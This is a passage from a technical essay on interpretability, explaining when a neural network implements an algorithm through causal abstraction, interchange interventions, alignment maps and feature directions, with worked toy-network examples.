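Chalmers's solution is to describe a system's state as a list of substates, one for each of several parts. He calls this a combinatorial-state automaton. Each part must correspond to a separate physical region, and for every combination of substates, its next substate must depend on the other parts and the input in the way the automaton specifies. With three parts that can each take ten values, there are 1,000 combinations for each input, and changing one part alone must have the specified effect in all of them.

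A system can still meet the requirement trivially, but only if every part records the whole previous state. A system with three parts then triples in size at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers thinks that even a system this large should not count as an implementation. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open.

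He also worries that requiring separate regions may be too strict, because a computer with virtual memory may store one variable in different places at different times. Dropping the requirement altogether would make the automaton's parts meaningless, because one could then define each part by an arbitrary mapping from the state of the whole system. Neural networks raise the same difficulty, since the directions that represent two variables often involve the same neurons.

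Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, which is the sequence of states the automaton actually goes through. This is a weaker result than Putnam's, and Chalmers agrees that Putnam's construction reproduces a trace. It is difficult to say whether a trace would be enough for a mind, but it is clearly not enough to explain a network, since researchers want to know what the network would do with other inputs.

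Another criticism is that a system may satisfy Chalmers's conditions for several automata at once. Shagrir, in *computation implementation cognition*, treats this as a problem for theories like Chalmers's, mainly because of what it implies for the idea that the right computation is sufficient for a mind. Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several automata and replies that each claim about what it implements is still objectively true or false. This seems acceptable for neural networks too, but it means that evidence for one algorithm does not automatically count against another, since the second may describe the same process in less detail.

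### Algorithms, maps and other networks

People use "isomorphism" to mean at least three things: that a network matches an algorithm, that its representations match the domain they are about, or that it matches another network.

The days of the week illustrate structural correspondence, the philosophers' term for a match between representations and their domain. Suppose a network represents each day by a point on a circle, with each day 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees further round than the day before. Sunday is then next to Monday, as it is in the week, whereas on a straight line the two would be at opposite ends. Tuesday, three days after Saturday, is 154.3 degrees further round than Saturday. Engels and colleagues reported circles of this kind in language models in a 2025 paper.

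The points on the circle stand for particular days because of their connections to other things, such as the word "Monday" in the input, which produces one of them. The circle alone is not enough, because the seven notes of a musical scale also form a cycle and would match it just as well. The circle also does not determine which point is Monday, just as the counter's structure did not determine which number corresponds to green.

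A structural correspondence also doesn't show which algorithm the network runs. The network could arrange the days in a circle but look up each answer in a memorised table of 49, one for each combination of day and shift, without rotating anything. Conversely, a network could give the seven days codes in no geometrical order and still step correctly from each code to the next, which would match an algorithm that counts forward one day at a time.

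Two networks can match even if no one has an algorithm or a domain in mind. The simplest case is a copy of a network in which two neurons in the same layer are swapped, along with all their connections. The copy gives the same outputs, and its states pair one-to-one with the original's. But two networks that run the same algorithm need not match in such detail. One might test whether two numbers are equal by subtracting them, and the other by checking whether each is at least as large as the other.

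### Why one-to-one is often too strict

A strict isomorphism between a network and an algorithm pairs each state of one with exactly one state of the other, so the algorithm would need as many states as the network and would simplify nothing. Useful algorithms have far fewer states, so many network states must correspond to each algorithm state. A mapping that preserves structure but may send several states to one is called a homomorphism. Many claims that a network is isomorphic to an algorithm are really claims about a homomorphism.

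Leaving out detail can also make an explanation more accurate. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, about a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since this suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. The better explanation is that the target was red, which groups crimson with scarlet.

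A drawback of many-to-one mappings is that two networks can share an algorithm without being isomorphic to each other, since they may differ in everything the mappings leave out.

### Causal abstraction

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a precise account of what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. It describes both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from those of other variables. In a network, the variables are usually neurons. An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms, most simply with a fixed value.

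Let *L* be the low-level model (the network) and *H* the high-level model (the algorithm). Two mappings connect them: τ translates states of *L* into states of *H*, and ω translates interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. The condition is that, for every intervention *i* in the chosen set,

τ(Run(*L* with *i*)) = Run(*H* with ω(*i*)).

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm and run that. If the two sides always agree, the algorithm correctly predicts both the network's internal states and its output under all these interventions. Chalmers wanted this kind of requirement, and the rock fails it because nothing ensures the right result when we intervene on it.

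In the simplest case, which Geiger and colleagues call constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons. *Causal Abstraction* shows that one can always build such a mapping by ignoring some of the neurons, merging the others into groups, and then merging the many values of each group into the few values of the algorithm's variable.

Geiger and colleagues also allow a researcher to redescribe the network reversibly before grouping its variables, for example by replacing two neurons' values with their sum and difference. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted redescriptions, because without any restriction nearly every network would implement nearly every algorithm.

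### A network that compares pairs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. An algorithm for this checks whether the first two objects are equal (*B*₁), whether the last two are equal (*B*₂), and then whether these two answers agree (*C*).

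A small hand-built network can do the same. Suppose that each object is a 0 or a 1, and call the four inputs *x*₁ to *x*₄. The network uses the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its first hidden layer has four neurons:

- *p*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *p*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)
- *q*₁ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄) and *q*₂ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

If the first two inputs are equal, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two neurons is 1 and the other is 0. The sum *p* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ is therefore the size of the difference, and *q* = *q*₁ + *q*₂ is the same for the other pair. The second hidden layer also has four neurons:

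- *r*₁ = ReLU(*p* − *q*) and *r*₂ = ReLU(*q* − *p*)
- *r*₃ = *p* and *r*₄ = *q*

The output neuron combines them with weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

*y* = ReLU(*r*₁ + *r*₂ − 0.99*r*₃ − 0.99*r*₄).

The answer is yes when *y* is 0 and no when it is positive. The last two weights must be negative. If they were +0.99, two pairs that each contain two different objects would give an output of 1.98, and the network would wrongly answer no.

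In the alignment between the network and the algorithm, *B*₁ is true when *p*₁ = *p*₂, *B*₂ is true when *q*₁ = *q*₂, and *C* is true when *y* is 0. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the second hidden layer.

On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer should be no. An interchange intervention changes one variable to the value it would have on another input, called the source. Suppose the source is (0, 1, 0, 0), in which only the first pair differs, so *p*₁ = 0 and *p*₂ = 1. We run the network on the original input, called the base, but set *p*₁ and *p*₂ to their source values.

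| | Ordinary run | With *p*₁ and *p*₂ from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| *p*₁, *p*₂, *q*₁, *q*₂ | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃, *r*₄ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Weighted sum | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98 |
| *y* | 0.01 | 0 |
| Answer | no | yes |

In the algorithm, the corresponding intervention sets *B*₁ to false, its value on the source. *B*₂ is still false, so the two agree and the answer changes from no to yes. The translated result from the network is the same, with *B*₁ false, *B*₂ false and *C* true. The network outputs yes even though its input has not changed and the right answer for that input is no. This is good evidence that its later calculations depend on *p*₁ and *p*₂ in the way the algorithm requires.

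The match depends on which inputs we allow. With the input (0, 1, 0, 0.004), both pairs differ, so the algorithm outputs yes. But the network's weighted sum is 0.996 − 0.99 × 1.004, or about 0.002, so it outputs no. The network treats a very small difference as no difference if the other difference is large enough. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network when every input is 0 or 1, but not for all numbers.

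### Interchange intervention accuracy

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that research on large trained networks aims for approximate causal abstraction rather than a perfect match. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in both.

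This is a stricter test than checking the network's answers. Ordinary accuracy is the special case where the base and the source are the same input, so the intervention changes nothing. The network above is right on all 16 inputs, but we cannot tell from this which of its neurons correspond to *B*₁.

Suppose a researcher guesses that *B*₁ corresponds to *p*₁ alone. If we copy only *p*₁ from the source, the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's in 176 of the 256 combinations of base and source (69%). The guess fails, for example, when the first pair is (1, 1) in the base and (0, 1) in the source. The algorithm's *B*₁ changes from true to false, but *p*₁ is 0 on both inputs, so copying it has no effect. If we copy both *p*₁ and *p*₂, the answers agree in all 256 combinations.

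A score of 69% is only 19 points above that of an intervention that does nothing, which would score 50% because *B*₁ has the same value in the base and the source in half of the combinations. It is therefore important to compare scores with such a baseline. An average can also hide rare failures. *Causal Abstraction* mentions using the largest mismatch instead of the average, and points out that safety may require a perfectly faithful account on some kinds of input.

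A network can score perfectly on the test for *B*₁ at a layer where it has not yet compared *x*₁ and *x*₂. If a hidden layer only stored the two numbers and a later layer compared them, copying the hidden layer's state from a source would transfer both numbers, and therefore whether they are equal.

This problem arises in practice. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) looked for variables in two trained networks, one that compared objects and one that judged whether one word entails another, as "puppy" entails "dog". It found a perfect alignment with a yes-or-no variable in both. But the supposed representation of entailment could be broken down into separate representations of the words' identities. The representation of equality could not, which makes it much more plausible that the network had computed equality by that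 point.

### Learning the alignment

The hand-built network keeps *B*₁ and *B*₂ in separate neurons, but training rarely produces such a clean separation. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the task with two pairs, no grouping of the neurons matched the algorithm. They found a match only after rotating the activations of a hidden layer.

A small example shows why rotation helps. Suppose a layer has two neurons that store two variables *b*₁ and *b*₂, each 0 or 1, as follows:

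*h*₁ = 0.6*b*₁ − 0.8*b*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.8*b*₁ + 0.6*b*₂.

Each neuron depends on both variables. Suppose the base has *b*₁ = 1 and *b*₂ = 0, giving the activation (0.6, 0.8), and the source has *b*₁ = 0 and *b*₂ = 1, giving (−0.8, 0.6). Copying only the first neuron's value from the source into the base produces (−0.8, 0.8). This corresponds to *b*₁ = 0.16 and *b*₂ = 1.12, so both variables have changed and neither has a valid value.

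We can fix this by first translating both activations into *b*₁ and *b*₂, which the combinations 0.6*h*₁ + 0.8*h*₂ and −0.8*h*₁ + 0.6*h*₂ recover exactly. We then copy *b*₁ from the source. This changes only *b*₁ and gives *b*₁ = 0 and *b*₂ = 0, which translates back to the activation (0, 0).

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search, the method introduced in the 2023 paper on equality and entailment, finds one by training. The researcher first chooses an algorithm and a layer, then follows these steps:

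1. Choose a base and a source, and work out what the algorithm would output if one of its variables took its value from the source.
2. Rotate the network's activations for both inputs, copy the coordinates assigned to that variable from the source to the base, and rotate back.
3. Run the rest of the network, and adjust the rotation so that the output moves closer to the algorithm's.
4. Repeat with many pairs of inputs, then measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

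The network's weights stay fixed throughout. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), the translated activation also has a part that corresponds to none of the algorithm's variables and holds whatever else in the layer doesn't matter for the task. The translation need not be a rotation, but it must be reversible so that the result can be converted back to an ordinary activation after the swap.

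This relaxes Chalmers's demand for separate regions but keeps the independence he wanted. The variables can share all their neurons, as long as they occupy directions that researchers can change independently.

Training the alignment also risks finding a match when the network does not implement the algorithm. The method searches for a rotation that makes the network behave as the algorithm predicts, and Wang and Veitch's trained edits at random attention heads show how easily training can produce a desired behaviour. Testing on new inputs guards against simple overfitting. It helps even more to use inputs that differ in kind from the training inputs, and to train alignments for other algorithms in the same way for comparison.

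*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) tested whether Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, implements any of four candidate algorithms for deciding whether a price lies between two limits, such as whether $5.50 is between $3 and $8. The paper concluded that Alpaca uses two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the price is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit. The original search method required researchers to try different numbers of coordinates for each variable, which would have been slow in a model of this size, so the paper used a version that learns the number during training.

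Later researchers tested whether such findings help predict a model's behaviour when a task is changed. In the price task, for example, the price can be given in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira, which should not affect the comparison. Geiger and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would perform on changed versions of a task, including some where other methods of prediction could fail. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they applied their existing algorithm to the new input. These successful predictions support an algorithmic explanation more strongly than a high score on the original inputs does, because the alignment had not been trained to produce them.

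### Which claims need a matching algorithm

A claim about how a network gets from its input to its output requires a match of this kind. In the four-step algorithm for statements about cities, for example, the stored verdict at layer 15 is only one step. The network must also have a state that holds the city's country, and interventions on that state must affect the comparison with the country in the statement as the algorithm specifies.

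Suppose a researcher thinks they have found the internal state that represents Chicago's country. Replacing it with the corresponding state from a run about Toronto should make the model answer TRUE to "The city of Chicago is in Canada". But this would also happen if the state represented the city's identity, as with the word pairs. To distinguish the two, the researcher could ask the model about something that differs between cities, such as the mayor's name. If the state represents only the country, the swap should not change that answer.

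Monitoring or steering a model does not require full functional isomorphism. A claim that a model represents the days of the week as a circle requires a structural correspondence and evidence that the model uses it, but not a complete algorithm for working out dates.

Knowing the algorithm is most useful for predicting what a network will do on untested inputs. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child uses the general algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should also succeed with arrows. If the child fails, whatever corresponds to *B*₂ represents at best sameness of faces, rather than sameness in general. Similarly, even if the two variables correctly describe how Alpaca compares prices in dollars, researchers would still have to test whether it compares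 temperatures the same way.

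## How much freedom the mapping between network and algorithm may have

A network matches an algorithm only under some translation of its activations into the algorithm's variables. Researchers who require each variable to have its own neurons will miss many algorithms that trained networks implement. If they instead allow every reversible translation, they will also find algorithms that the networks don't implement, sometimes with perfect scores. So they have to justify which translations they allow.

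### A variable that appears after translation

Geiger and colleagues use a second model of the task of comparing two pairs of objects to show what a translation can do. The original algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair are equal (*B*₁ and *B*₂) and then compares the answers. The second model also checks whether the first pair is equal, and stores the result as *D*₁. It then computes the final answer, *D*₂, directly from all four objects and outputs a copy of it. None of its variables stands for whether the second pair is equal, but one can work this out from *D*₁ and *D*₂.

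| First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | *D*₁ | *D*₂ (final answer) | Do *D*₁ and *D*₂ agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no | no | yes |
| no | no | no | yes | no |

The last column is the same as the second, so "*D*₁ and *D*₂ agree" can serve as *B*₂. Replacing *D*₂ with this new variable loses no information, because *D*₂ is "yes" exactly when *D*₁ and the new variable agree. After the replacement, the second model is the original algorithm.

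The match also holds under interventions if we translate them too. Setting *B*₂ to "yes" in the algorithm corresponds to making *D*₂ a copy of *D*₁ in the second model, where the two were previously unconnected. Setting *B*₁ to "yes" corresponds to fixing *D*₁ at "yes" and changing the rule for *D*₂ so that *D*₂ depends only on the second pair. Both operations change how the model computes *D*₂, rather than just changing a stored value.

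Geiger and colleagues think there is a sense in which the second model represented whether the second pair was equal, even before anyone redescribed it. If two objects are the same, the operation that corresponds to "same" leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, while the operation for "different" alters it. On this view, the vehicle of the representation is something like the operation rather than a set of states. But they grant that we might not want to say that a child who solved the task in the same way represents sameness.

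The child's case seems the better guide. *D*₁ and *D*₂ together carry the information, which meets the first of Harding's conditions, but the model doesn't use it. No other part of the model uses *D*₁, and *D*₂ is already the final answer, so no judgement about the second pair helps to produce that answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

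### One network, two algorithms

A network can also match more than one algorithm. Consider a network that decides whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are different. It has four hidden neurons:

- *a* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *b* = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)
- *c* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) and *d* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

It outputs yes if 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* − *c* + 0.5*d* is greater than 0.25. This sum is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they are the same.

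One way to explain the network is to look for a circuit, a part that gives the same outputs when everything else is switched off. Of the 16 possible subsets of the four neurons, six give the right output on every input. The two smallest circuits, {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}, share no neurons and suggest different algorithms. The first computes whether either input is larger than the other, while the second computes whether at least one input is 1 but not both.

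The "at least one but not both" algorithm passes every interchange intervention on the whole network if *a*, *b* and *d* together stand for "at least one" and *c* stands for "both". The "either is larger" algorithm fails some if *a* and *b* stand for its two variables. On the input (1, 0), setting *a* to 0 should change the answer to no, but *d* keeps the sum at 0.5 and the network still answers yes.

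A linear translation makes the algorithm fit the network. Suppose we keep *a*, *b* and *c* but replace *d* with *e* = *d* − *a* − *b* − 2*c*, which is 0 on every ordinary input. The sum that determines the answer is then *a* + *b* + 0.5*e*. Setting *a* to 0 while holding *e* fixed lowers *d* as well, and the network answers no, as the algorithm requires. Both algorithms now have perfect scores on the same network, and the choice between them depends on whether we allow this translation.

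Méloux and colleagues found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that such cases also arise in very small trained networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as showing that researchers can align several algorithms with one network, and one algorithm with different subspaces of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that the alignment maps between a given pair of causal models are not unique.

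This is a problem when a researcher finds one circuit and calls it *the* mechanism. If they disabled {*a*, *b*} in the four-neuron network to stop it from comparing its inputs, it would still answer every question correctly. It is not a problem for someone who only wants to predict the network's answers. They can use either "at least one but not both" or "either is larger", since both are true of the network in some sense.

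### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues tested how much the choice of alignment map matters by comparing three kinds. An identity map leaves the activations unchanged, and the researchers search for the neurons that best fit each variable. A linear map rotates or reflects the activations, as in distributed alignment search. The non-linear map is a RevNet, a type of neural network that can be run backwards exactly, and adding layers makes the map more flexible.

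The main task was to compare two pairs of objects, where each object was a list of four numbers. Small networks with three hidden layers of 16 neurons reached over 99% accuracy on it. Identity maps generally gave the lowest interchange intervention accuracy. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy for the algorithm that checks both pairs fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the information is harder to find there. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. A claim about which layer holds a variable may therefore be true only for one class of maps.

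The most flexible maps also achieved over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, so it would be unreasonable to say that they compare pairs by this algorithm.

In the second task, Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters had to complete short stories, like the one about Mary and John, by naming the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm checks which of the two names the story repeats, stores the result, and gives the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Sutter and colleagues could still use non-linear maps to align the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect for all the models before any training. For the two smallest models, it was somewhat worse after training.

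A model that can't do the task can still agree perfectly with an algorithm that can, because an interchange intervention nearly always combines two different inputs. Only when the base and the source are the same does the map leave the activation alone, so that the model gives its ordinary, often wrong, answer. Otherwise, the swap produces a new combination, and training can shape the map so that this combination translates back into an activation that leads to the desired name. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the model gets the task right without an intervention, and researchers need to report both the score and the model's accuracy without intervention.

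### Why a perfect map exists

Sutter and colleagues also proved that for any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions, some alignment map makes the two agree under every interchange intervention.

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, and for every possible output, some activation makes the rest of the network produce that output.
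- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The last assumption excludes the untrained models from the theorem, so the results for those are purely experimental.

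A small example makes the proof easier to follow. Suppose each of the four objects is 0 or 1, which gives 16 possible inputs, numbered 1 to 16. The algorithm checks whether the objects in the first pair are equal, stores the answer as *B*₁, and then compares *B*₁ with the answer for the second pair. The network has a hidden layer with two neurons.

1. Translate the activation for input *i* into the pair (*i*, *i*). Each number identifies the whole input, so we can let the first one stand for *B*₁ by looking up whether input *i* has an equal first pair.
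2. Copy the first number from a source *s* into a base *b*. This gives (*s*, *b*). The two numbers are always equal in ordinary runs, so this pair is new, and the map may translate it back into any activation that is not already in use.
3. Work out what the algorithm would answer with *B*₁ from *s* and the second pair from *b*. Choose an unused activation that makes the network give that answer.

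Each of the 16 × 15 = 240 mixed pairs needs its own activation, and there are enough because infinitely many activations lead to each answer. In the other 16 pairs, *s* and *b* are the same, so nothing changes and the network is right by the last assumption. The match is therefore perfect in all 256 cases.

But the map is now a table of 240 answers, and whoever wrote it used the algorithm to fill it in. The network only had to keep its inputs distinct and be able to give either answer. Chalmers's conditions for implementation had a similar loophole, but only for a system that grew at every step. Here the network doesn't need to grow, because a single number of unlimited precision can identify any input.

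The existence of such a map doesn't mean that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues also tried to align the pair-comparing networks with an algorithm that merely copies the first object and does everything else in one step. Accuracy stayed at about 50%, which is chance, with all three kinds of map. When they trained a RevNet on 1,000 examples, it fitted them with over 99% accuracy. With 1,280,000 examples it never exceeded 55%, even on its training examples, apparently because the full table was too complicated for it.

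These results lead to what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Allowing only linear maps assumes that networks encode variables linearly, which may be false. But dropping the restriction allows maps that perform the algorithm's computation themselves, and there is no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much.

### Linear maps

One argument for linear maps is that the next layer largely computes weighted sums of the activation, so it could easily read a variable that a linear map isolates. The best evidence for linear maps comes from a further experiment by Sutter and colleagues, where they knew which algorithm each network used. The task involved three pairs of objects, and the answer was yes if the middle pair matched and at least one of the outer pairs did too. One algorithm checks the middle pair on its own, while the other checks it only together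 with each outer pair in turn.

Sutter and colleagues trained two networks, each to use a different algorithm. In the network that checked the pairs together, linear maps scored about 100% for the algorithm it was trained to use and 75% for the other. In the network that checked the middle pair on its own, they scored about 100% and 65%. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly for both algorithms in both networks, so their scores could not be used to identify which algorithm each network was trained to use.

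Allowing only linear maps may still exclude true claims. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. For example, the symbol A might add 10 along its direction if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so the sequence AA gives 11. No rotation can separate "A comes first" from "A comes second", since both are stored along the same line, but the network can recover both as easily as we read the digits of 11. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. Circles, such as the one for the days of the week, are not exceptions because a linear map can isolate the plane that contains them.

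Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also support false claims. They imagine a language model that correctly makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects, and add one neuron to it. The neuron encodes whether the subject is a man or a woman, but the rest of the model doesn't use it. Suppose the activation is (*g*, *n*), where *g* is the new neuron's value (−1 for a man and 1 for a woman) and *n* controls the verb. The model writes "is" when *n* is negative and "are" when it is positive. "The man next to the counter" might give (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" (1, −0.5), so the model correctly continues both with "is".

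Suppose we copy the value along the direction halfway between the two axes from the woman's sentence to the man's. The activations differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along that direction is (1, 1), so the patched activation is (0, 0.5) and the model writes "are". Copying the other way gives (0, −1.5), and the model writes "is". Both results match an absurd algorithm that gives women plural verbs, even though gender has no effect on the verb in this model.

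The paper calls such a combination a parasite feature, because it joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated one that steers the output. It resembles the patching illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, except that the model does use the steering direction on ordinary inputs. The researchers also found parasite features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition by training linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account, even with linear maps.

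### Simple maps and maps that generalise

Another option is to allow non-linear maps but prefer simple ones, since a map with few parameters can't contain a long table of answers. An eight-layer RevNet aligned the algorithm with the 410-million-parameter Pythia model almost perfectly at every stage of training. RevNets with one or two layers did so only later in training, and linear maps came close only when training was complete. So the complexity of the map required seems to reflect what the model has learned.

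It is hard to decide how complex the mapping may be. Researchers faced the same question about probes, and neither control tasks nor the alternatives to them have produced an agreed limit. Any fixed limit might also exclude a network that really uses a complicated code, which its later layers decode. As with probes, reporting scores for several levels of complexity, along with scores for an untrained copy of the model, is more informative than setting a single limit.

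One can also require a map to work on new inputs, which addresses the worry about a table of answers. In the main experiment with stories, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and Minder's group used different names for testing, they could no longer align the untrained model, even with a complex map. For the fully trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. This is probably the paper's most useful result for anyone who wants to keep using non-linear maps.

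But it matters which inputs count as new. The pair-comparing networks with random weights scored over 80% on test inputs that the map had not seen, because those inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs. The parasite feature in the example would also generalise well, since the unread neuron distinguishes men from women in any sentence.

A test that requires generalisation can also miss real algorithms. A model might use an algorithm only for familiar names, and a failure on other names would then limit the claim but not refute it. A map may also fail because it was trained badly. In one of five versions of the 410-million-parameter model, the researchers found no good alignment although the model had learned the task, and they suspect that the map was poorly trained. Some maps scored badly for a long time and then improved suddenly, so someone who stopped training early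 would have wrongly concluded that there was no match.

### Maps tied to what later layers read

The translation example and the parasite feature each rely on a variable that nothing in the model reads, *D*₁ in one case and the gender neuron in the other. This suggests allowing a map only if later layers read what it isolates.

This requirement needs careful wording, because later layers do read part of the parasite feature, namely *n*. But *n* is −0.5 for both the man and the woman, so the part that later layers read doesn't vary with gender on ordinary inputs, and the safeguard against the patching illusion works here too. A parasite feature could still pass if the concept and the steering direction were correlated in the test data, for instance if most women in the sentences came in groups. Researchers should therefore choose sentences in which gender and number vary independently.

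A strict version of this requirement would exclude information that a model holds in reserve. For example, a test on ordinary runs might show that later layers don't use the information that backup heads carry. So the requirement suits claims about how a model normally produces its answers better than claims about everything it could do.

### The defence from generalisation and prediction

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but don't think it makes causal abstraction trivial. From a map that satisfies the definition, we can learn how to control the network in terms we understand, such as "same shape", and how to change one variable without disturbing the others. One could even see it as good news that this is possible for every network that does a task. They are inclined to regard a match under some suitable class of translations as sufficient for implementation, but acknowledge that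 some of the interventions may be too complex to carry out in practice.

Geiger and colleagues find it hard to see what more we could demand if we only want to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs. But researchers observe only a small sample of what a model does, and most tasks are open-ended, so a good explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues see this as a reason to restrict the maps. In the earlier example, a child who checks the second pair separately can apply the same check to arrows. The model that computes *D*₂ from all four objects has no such check, so we have no reason to expect it to handle arrows, even if it handles every familiar combination correctly.

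On this view, a linear map is a good choice if it tends to find vehicles that are "native to how the system works", because those are the ones that new inputs are likely to affect in the right way. The appropriate restriction may then differ between brains and artificial networks. This justification is better than a general preference for simplicity because researchers can test it by checking whether algorithms found with linear maps predict behaviour on new versions of a task. However, it doesn't define "native", so researchers can't decide in advance whether a particular map qualifies.

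Prediction can also help us choose between algorithms when several fit. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two items are equal, except for one unequal pair that it treats as equal. An algorithm that includes this exception matches the network perfectly, unlike the ordinary algorithm. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the ordinary algorithm may still be the better explanation, partly because it is simpler and simple algorithms may be more useful for prediction. We can say that the network misrepresents the pair only if we prefer the ordinary algorithm, because under the other one, treating that pair as equal is correct.

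*Parasite Features* challenges the claim that a match is sufficient, because its maps are linear and interventions based on them work. The appeal to prediction partly answers this challenge. If the model followed an algorithm that gives women plural verbs, it would write "are" after "The woman next to the counter", but it writes "is". This parasite feature therefore does not predict the model's ordinary behaviour, although its map would generalise to new sentences. If a false algorithm gave the right output on every ordinary input, this test would not expose it, and researchers would have to check what the later layers read.

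### What a match shows once the maps are stated

A claim that a network implements an algorithm should specify what kind of map between them is allowed. The full claim is that some map of that kind makes the network's output agree with the algorithm's, at a stated rate, for stated inputs and interventions. How much this tells us depends on what else would pass the same test. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model scored perfectly on familiar names when the map was an eight-layer RevNet, but this is uninformative because the model scored just as well before training. With unfamiliar names, the same method succeeded on the trained model and failed on the untrained one, which is good evidence that the trained model distinguishes the two kinds of story in a way that can control its answer.

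The evidence may still fit several algorithms. Joshi and colleagues say that it identifies a class of explanations that the interactions tried so far can't distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. For the network that checks whether two inputs differ, ordinary runs can't distinguish "either is larger" from "at least one but not both", and interchange interventions can do so only if we rule out the linear translation that replaces *d*.

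The same applies to the idea that layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B stores a verdict on whether a statement is true. There would be strong evidence for this if a rotation made it possible to transfer the verdict between statements about cities and statements about Spanish words, including subjects not used to find the rotation, and the same procedure failed on an untrained copy of the model. A flexible non-linear map that worked only on the cities used to train it would be evidence of little more than that the layer represents different statements differently.

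## Whether a feature can be identified with one direction

Most interpretability methods assume that a network encodes a concept along a line in activation space. This assumption narrows the choice of alignment map considerably, but it does not determine which line, and different methods yield different ones.

Suppose a researcher has found a direction for truth at layer 15. They could claim that it predicts whether statements are true, that the network uses it, or that it *is* the network's truth feature. The third claim can hold for only one direction, whereas many directions can predict truth and several can affect the network's answers.

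### Three methods, three directions

Suppose again that a network encodes truth along (1, 0) and formality along (0.6, 0.8). The best probe then uses (0.8, −0.6), while the difference of averages gives (1, 0) if formality is equally common among true and false statements.

A sparse autoencoder may give a third answer. Its encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder adds up the features' directions to rebuild the activation. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and keeps the features sparse, either by capping how many can be active or by penalising their total strength. If truth and formality are each 0 or 1, a true and formal statement has the activation (1.6, 0.8). Rebuilding this from the truth and formality directions takes two features with a total strength of 2, whereas a single feature along (0.89, 0.45) can rebuild it with a strength of 1.79.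 Training therefore favours a feature for "true and formal" and leaves the truth direction, (1, 0), for statements that are true but informal. If most of the true statements are formal, someone searching the autoencoder's features for truth will probably pick the "true and formal" one.

| Method | Direction | Angle to (1, 0) | Change in truth when added | Change in formality when added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
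| Probe | (0.8, −0.6) | 37° | +1.25 | −0.75 |
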